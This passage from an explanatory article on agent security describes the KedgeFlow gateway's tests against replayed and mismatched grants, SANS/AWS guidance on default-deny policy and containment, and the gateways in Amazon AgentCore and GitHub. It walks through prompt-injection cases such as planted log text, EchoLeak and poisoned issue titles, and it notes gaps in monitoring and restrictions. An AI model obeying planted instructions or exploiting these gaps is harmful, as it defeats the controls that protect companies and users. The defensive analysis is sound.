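An agent that presents the test node's grant for the production node fails at step 4. The request doesn't match the grant, and the agent can't edit the grant without invalidating its signature. The grant also contains a fingerprint of the tool's description. The NSA warns that MCP servers can often change what a tool does after a user has approved it, but in KedgeFlow a new description would not match the grant.

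Reuse is harder to prevent, because if checking a permission and marking it as used were separate steps, two gateways could both check it before either marked it. KedgeFlow's gateways share one database, which checks and marks the permission in a single indivisible step. The database runs these steps one at a time, so the second request always finds the permission already used.

He and Yu prove from this that at most one attempt can claim each permission. The proof requires that all gateways use the same database and that nobody restores an old copy of it, which would make used permissions valid again. If the controller replaces a grant before the agent uses it, the new grant shares the old one's single use, so the agent doesn't gain an extra attempt.

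### What the tests establish

In He and Yu's test of the claim step, 32 or 128 simultaneous requests competed for each of 82 permissions. Of the 6,560 attempts, 82 succeeded, one for each permission. They then sent 32 copies of one request through the whole gateway at once. One copy drained the node, and the gateway refused the other 31. The table shows this test and four of their other tests.

| Test | Did the controller issue a grant? | Times the grant was claimed | Changes to the target |
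|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text leads the agent to request an unapproved drain | No | 0 | 0 |
| The agent presents a grant for one node to drain another | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 32 copies of the same request arrive together | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The response gets lost and the agent tries again | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The agent requests a harmful drain under a lax policy | Yes | 1 | 1 |

In the test with the lost response, the gateway couldn't determine whether the drain had happened, so it recorded the outcome as unknown and refused the second attempt. Refusing is safer for actions that do damage when repeated, but someone then has to find out whether the first attempt went through. A crash partway through can also leave a permission used up with no recorded result, and KedgeFlow doesn't yet have tools to repair that.

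The policy allowed the harmful drain. The signature was valid and the request matched the grant, so the gateway let it through. KedgeFlow can restrict an agent to what the company's rules permit, but the company still has to write good rules.

These tests used no language model. A script sent the compromised agent's requests, which is reasonable because a gateway should refuse a bad request whatever caused it. But a small piece of test code also stood in for the controller, and it approved requests when a trusted reviewer's flag was set or the policy was deliberately lax. In a real company, admission is probably the hardest step, because a person or program has to judge whether draining that node today is a good idea, perhaps from logs that outsiders can write to. The AIOps experiments showed that text planted in logs can lead to a convincing but false diagnosis.

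All the tests ran on one computer, against a mock-up that could check a node's version and change the node in a single step. Some real cloud services may not offer this. With those services, a gateway can only check the version shortly before it sends the command, and the node may change in between.

KedgeFlow also handles each permission separately. Suppose a service needs two of its three nodes to stay up. Two agents could each hold a valid grant to drain a different node, and the service would fail once both had acted. This example comes from He and Yu, who leave the coordination to future work. They have published their code and logs so others can repeat the tests, but there are no results yet from a real cluster or a company using the system.

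### The SANS and AWS guidance

Companies that already run agents can adopt simpler controls. In September 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of SANS and three other AWS specialists. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises the guidance, which offers expert advice rather than experimental results.

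Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend checking permissions when the agent retrieves data. Before the results reach the context window, the company's existing access system should remove any record the user isn't allowed to see, because planted text can't make a model reveal data it never received. This check would have helped in the Supabase case if the developer's account couldn't open the table of tokens. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, which stole data the employee was allowed to read.

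They describe default deny for tool calls as the most critical design pattern for securing agents, and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as ways to apply it. Each call should go through a policy engine that considers what the call affects and what would happen if it went wrong. High-impact actions should always go to a person, however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended if the system is highly confident. Companies should also keep backups that nobody can alter, in storage the agent's credentials can't reach. Such backups would have limited the damage in TrendAI's test, where an agent encrypted every customer's email address.

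The guidance also covers what to do when these controls fail. Monitoring software has to learn what an agent normally does, because software built for human users can mistake a coding agent's normal activity for an attack. According to Help Net Security, the guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the alarms, starting with the riskiest agents. The article points out that these agents run without tuned alarms during that period. If an attacker is already active then, the software may also learn the attacker's behaviour as normal.

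When an agent misbehaves, the company should contain it in four places at once:

| Layer | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Identity | Revokes the agent's credentials and ends its sessions |
| Network | Blocks outgoing connections |
| Tools | Turns off the agent's tools and preserves its current state |
| Data | Restricts access to data and records more detail |

A "circuit breaker" should suspend the agent as soon as it crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person to confirm. The company should also keep every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter.

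The order of containment steps can matter. For example, an automated response that revoked stolen tokens a few seconds before cutting the network connection could trigger the Miasma worm to wipe the machine. Containment also comes after the first harmful action. An agent can read a table and post its contents in well under a second, so an alarm mainly limits what the attacker does next.

AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse's own summary of the guidance, promotes Amazon's GuardDuty as delivering the recommended monitoring "today", and the SANS Institute marks AWS's session at the accompanying event as AWS-sponsored. The default-deny advice agrees with He and Yu's design and doesn't depend on Amazon's products, since Open Policy Agent would work as well. The case for continuous monitoring leads more directly to products AWS sells. Rittenhouse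 also recommends temporary, narrow credentials for every agent, but AWS's own starter toolkit still came with a very broad default role in June.

### What a gateway costs

Under default deny, an agent can't use a new tool until someone writes a rule for it. Goel warns that a mistake in the rules can create a weakness or stop the agent from working. A team under pressure may get the agent working again with a rule that permits everything, which would have the same effect as the lax policy in KedgeFlow's test. Each system newly connected to KedgeFlow also needs its own review, to find other routes to that system and decide what to do when an outcome is uncertain.

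Employees can also create new routes around a restriction. TechRadar describes a company whose MCP connection kept an AI assistant out of the company's internal documentation. An employee asked the assistant whether a new API token would provide another way in, and the token did. The employee was probably just trying to work, but the restriction no longer protected the documentation. The report comes from NordLayer, which sells security software, but the incident is plausible. A company can reduce this risk by limiting who may create tokens and by giving employees an approved way to get what they need.

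In Goel's qualitative ratings, a policy check usually adds little delay compared with waiting for a person. But KedgeFlow refuses every new action if the gateway's database or token service fails. If the agent's job is to repair outages, this could happen during an outage. Engineers would therefore need a separate emergency route, with credentials the agent can't reach.

The hardest drawback to avoid is probably that people approve requests without reading them. KedgeFlow guarantees that the action a person approved is the one that runs, but it can't make the person read the request. The approval page can help by showing the recorded action and target rather than the agent's description of them. An engineer has a fair chance of noticing the problem if the page names a production database, but almost none if it shows the agent's description, "routine maintenance on the test cluster".

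A gateway is also an attractive target, as the attacks on LiteLLM showed. He and Yu's guarantees assume that nobody has compromised the gateway, the controller or the people who set policy. A company can limit the damage from a compromised gateway by running separate gateways for separate systems, and by having each one obtain short-lived credentials instead of storing permanent ones. The company still has to trust the gateway, but this is better than trusting the agent, because a gateway can be a fairly small program that follows fixed rules and doesn't have to interpret text written by strangers.

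### Gateways in use

Two large companies offer gateways of this kind. Amazon's policy engine for AgentCore became generally available on 3 March 2026. It intercepts calls between agents and tools, and a security team can edit its rules without changing the agent's code.

GitHub uses a similar design in Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents in build pipelines. As GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains, the agent runs in a container with restricted internet access, and a gateway in a separate container holds all the credentials for MCP tools. The agent also doesn't receive the key for its language model, because its requests to the model go through another service. This improves on the pipelines that Guan attacked, where the agent could leak the model's key because it was on the agent's machine.

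In this design, the agent can only propose changes to the repository, which GitHub's software holds back and analyses after the agent has finished (InfoQ, 2026). A planted issue title could still lead the agent to propose a harmful change or put private code into a comment, and the analysis would have to catch it. But the agent would have no publishing token for an attacker to steal. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* is still a working draft, though it documents software already in use.

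There is little evidence of how well these products work in practice. InfoQ quotes an informed endorsement from Eddie Aftandilian of the security company XBOW, who wrote that GitHub's guardrails make it possible to use agents in "real production repositories". But there seem to be no public figures for how many harmful requests either gateway has stopped, or how much legitimate work it has blocked. A company can measure how much legitimate work a gateway would block by recording its decisions for a few weeks before enforcing them, then reading the ordinary requests it would have refused.
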